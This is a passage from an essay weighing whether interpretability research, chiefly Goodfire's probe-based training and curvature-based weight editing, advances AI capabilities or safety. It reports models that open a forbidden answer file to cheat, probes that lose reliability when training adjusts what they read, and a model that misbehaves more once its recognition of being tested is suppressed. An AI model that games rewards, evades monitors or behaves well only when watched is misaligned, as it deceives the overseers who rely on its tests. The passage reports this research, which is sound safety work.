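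The probes also remained usable as monitors. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activity as on the frozen copy's. At test time the monitoring probes caught 56% of hallucinations, although the model still mishandled 42% of those. McGrath said in the interview that when training went on too long, the model became incoherent before the probes failed. These results are encouraging, but they come from one behaviour in one fairly small model.

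Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, extended the approach to other behaviours and to models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their training objective adds a penalty to the usual one:

L(θ) = R(θ) + λω(θ)

R is the error on the task, ω measures how much the model expresses or relies on an unwanted concept, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the team gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers that the models were not supposed to open. Ordinary training taught the models to open it almost every time, and the penalty reduced this to nearly zero. When the team moved on to chess problems, a model without the earlier penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time, while a model with it did so less than 1% of the time.

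The original probe became much less reliable when training could directly adjust the activity it read, but a newly fitted probe could usually still detect the concept. Booth puts the models at about 1/300 the size of leading systems, so nobody knows whether these results hold at that scale.

### Capability, safety or both

Reducing hallucinations improves both safety and capability. A model that invents a drug dose can hurt someone who trusts it. Customers will also pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes, and they can use it for work the old one was too unreliable to do. The result would probably count as safety under Hendrycks's before-and-after test, because the benchmark scores barely changed.

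The method has more potential for spillover than the result. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can easily check answers, as in mathematics and programming. If probes can provide rewards as easily elsewhere, developers can train models on many more kinds of task. Prasad and colleagues suggest using probes to shorten code and reasoning without hurting performance, which would provide the same capability with less computation. In a medical-imaging test by Fel and colleagues, reducing a model's reliance on a misleading clue made the model more accurate on images where that clue suggested the wrong answer.

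### Separating memorisation from reasoning

An earlier Goodfire study looks closer to pure capability research. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split a model's weight matrices into components and estimated each one's curvature, which is roughly how sharply the model's error would rise if that component changed. They averaged the curvature over many texts. For example, if one component has a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 texts, its average is 1. If another has a curvature of 100 on a single memorised passage and zero on the other 999 texts, its average is only 0.1, so low average curvature can be a sign of memorisation.

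The team approximated each component's curvature as λᵢμⱼ. Here μⱼ measures how strongly the inputs to the matrix vary along one direction, and λᵢ does the same for the gradients at its output. In three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, they kept the components with the highest curvature until these accounted for 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. The effect varied greatly by task:

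| Task | Performance retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On one problem, the edited model correctly set up the sum 20 + 80 + 160 but answered 220. Its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so it was a worse language model overall despite small gains on some logic tests. A similar edit raised an image classifier's accuracy from 67.0% to 71.7%, but the team had deliberately trained that classifier on data with 10% wrong labels. Without the wrong labels, accuracy was 77.2%, so the edit recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

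McGrath hoped the method might shrink models or stop them from memorising during later training. Goodfire had pursued neither idea far, and he thought choosing better training data would probably shrink models more effectively. The finding is about a year old and has a plausible capability use, but no developer is publicly known to have adopted it.

### Publication and customers

Booth reports that Goodfire publishes its research freely, and Goodfire lists more than 30 releases between September 2024 and June 2026. But in the Cognitive Revolution interview, McGrath said the company was holding some results back for safety and commercial reasons. If researchers publish each step of a promising line of work and the last step turns out to be dangerous, they cannot take back the earlier steps. Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer, mentioned unpublished work on preventing flattery when models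 learn from people's preferences. Some months later, in November, Fel and colleagues published results on that problem. If this was the same project, someone who searched Goodfire's papers in the summer would have missed it.

Both men said nobody should yet use these techniques to train a frontier model. Anthropic plans to use interpretability to test its finished models, and training against the same tools could make that test worthless. McGrath suggested training with one set of tools and testing with another, but acknowledged that this is hypothetical. Given the current level of understanding, Balsam also advised against using the techniques to make models less deceptive.

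On internet forums, critics doubted that the company's incentives would support this caution. One commenter expected the leading AI companies to become its main customers, since most of the money is in training frontier models. McGrath thought this highly unlikely because there are so few such companies that each would want an exclusive deal, and each could learn the method and then stop working with Goodfire. The commenter answered that one of them could buy Goodfire.

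McGrath did not rule out selling them monitoring tools, or alignment techniques that bring a small capability gain. He also committed Goodfire not to work on self-improving superintelligence. His commercial argument is reasonable, but the company's plans may change. In 2025 SVDaily reported that Goodfire was planning joint projects with frontier developers. An exclusive deal would also be hard for outsiders to detect, because the customer would be paying partly for secrecy.

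### Uses that frontier laboratories have disclosed

The leading laboratories have disclosed several uses of interpretability on their own models, nearly all for safety. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) examined why GPT-4o began giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects after training on incorrect information about car maintenance. Using sparse autoencoders, OpenAI found a "misaligned persona" feature that became more active after such training. Strengthening the feature made the model behave worse, and weakening it improved the model's behaviour. Further training on correct information could also restore good behaviour. OpenAI suggested the feature might provide an early warning during training.

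According to Booth, Anthropic uses probes as guardrails to flag trouble before an answer reaches the user. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, describes a study of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. When researchers suppressed internal representations linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Good behaviour in a test may therefore depend partly on the model recognising that it is being tested. Anthropic has also used natural language autoencoders, which turn internal activity into readable text, to trace behaviour back to training data.

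These disclosures show that the laboratories have working tools and staff who know how to use them on commercial models. They do not show that anyone has used the tools to improve capabilities, but doing so would be a small step in practice. An engineer who can trace an unwanted behavior to a batch of training data can use the same method to find out why a model is poor at geometry, and outsiders would see no sign of the fix.

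Given the laboratories' incentives, we should expect to see mostly safety uses whether or not other uses exist. The disclosures make it more plausible that laboratories have tried interpretability for ordinary debugging, but they don't show how often it worked.

### Reasons to expect faster uptake

The earlier calculations of adoption lag assumed a constant yearly chance of use. Suppose instead that a finding had a 2% chance of uptake in each of the past four years and will have a 10% chance in each of the next four. The chance of at least one use is then 8% in the first period and 34% in the second. Even if we knew for certain that nobody used the finding in the first period, that would tell us almost nothing about the second. Nobody has measured such a rise, so any expectation of one is inferred from changes in tools, money and intent.

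Interpretability tools have improved. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Zvi's *I Can See Everything* points out that the old and new figures don't measure the same thing. Neel Nanda also doubts that understanding individual neurons will give a complete picture, since they may do something different in combination. But a developer can benefit from an explanation that is too incomplete for a safety guarantee, which fits Soares's forecast that capability gains would come first.

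AI agents could shorten the lag between a finding and its use. Jaffe and Sherburn reported in *TasteVal* (October 2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Agents with this skill could test hundreds of findings that no engineer has time to try. But the tasks came with a goal, and choosing good experiments towards a goal is easier than noticing that a paper on modular addition might help with something else.

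Cheaper experiments also help engineers who work without explanations. If an explanation saves a team 25 experiments at $10,000 each, it is worth $250,000. If agents cut the cost of each experiment to $1,000, the same explanation is worth only $25,000. Agents could therefore increase the number of findings that developers use while making each one less valuable, because trial and error would soon have led to the same improvement. Interpretability would keep more of its value where experiments remain expensive, as in the largest training runs.

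### The Bitter Lesson again

The main reason to doubt that major uptake will rise is Sutton's Bitter Lesson, which holds that methods that scale with computation tend to beat those that build in human knowledge. McGrath replies that Goodfire wants to add computation to training, in the form of AI models that inspect each update, rather than write human knowledge into networks. This answers the objection in principle, because such a method could improve as models and budgets grow. But McGrath also said that some versions currently need substantially more computation, and that any reduction in computation would have to come from learning with fewer examples, which Goodfire has yet to demonstrate at scale.

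The record of similar attempts is mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says that attempts to use maps of a model's features for practical tasks such as detecting lies generally did no better than simpler methods. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project by Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), found that a simple probe could identify a small model's correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly, but performance collapsed when they added the probe to the training reward. A LessWrong experiment, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, found little benefit from probes when a program could already detect the cheating from the model's output. Subtler cheating, for which a probe would be most useful, almost never appeared in training.

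These small experiments are evidence against the idea that a good probe automatically makes a good reward, though Goodfire would say that the details of the method decide whether it works. Goodfire's techniques are most likely to beat simpler ones on tasks where checking answers takes a lot of work and the model's internal activity contains information that its answers don't reveal. Hallucinations fit that description, but mathematics and programming mostly don't, since reinforcement learning already has accurate rewards for them that are easy to compute.
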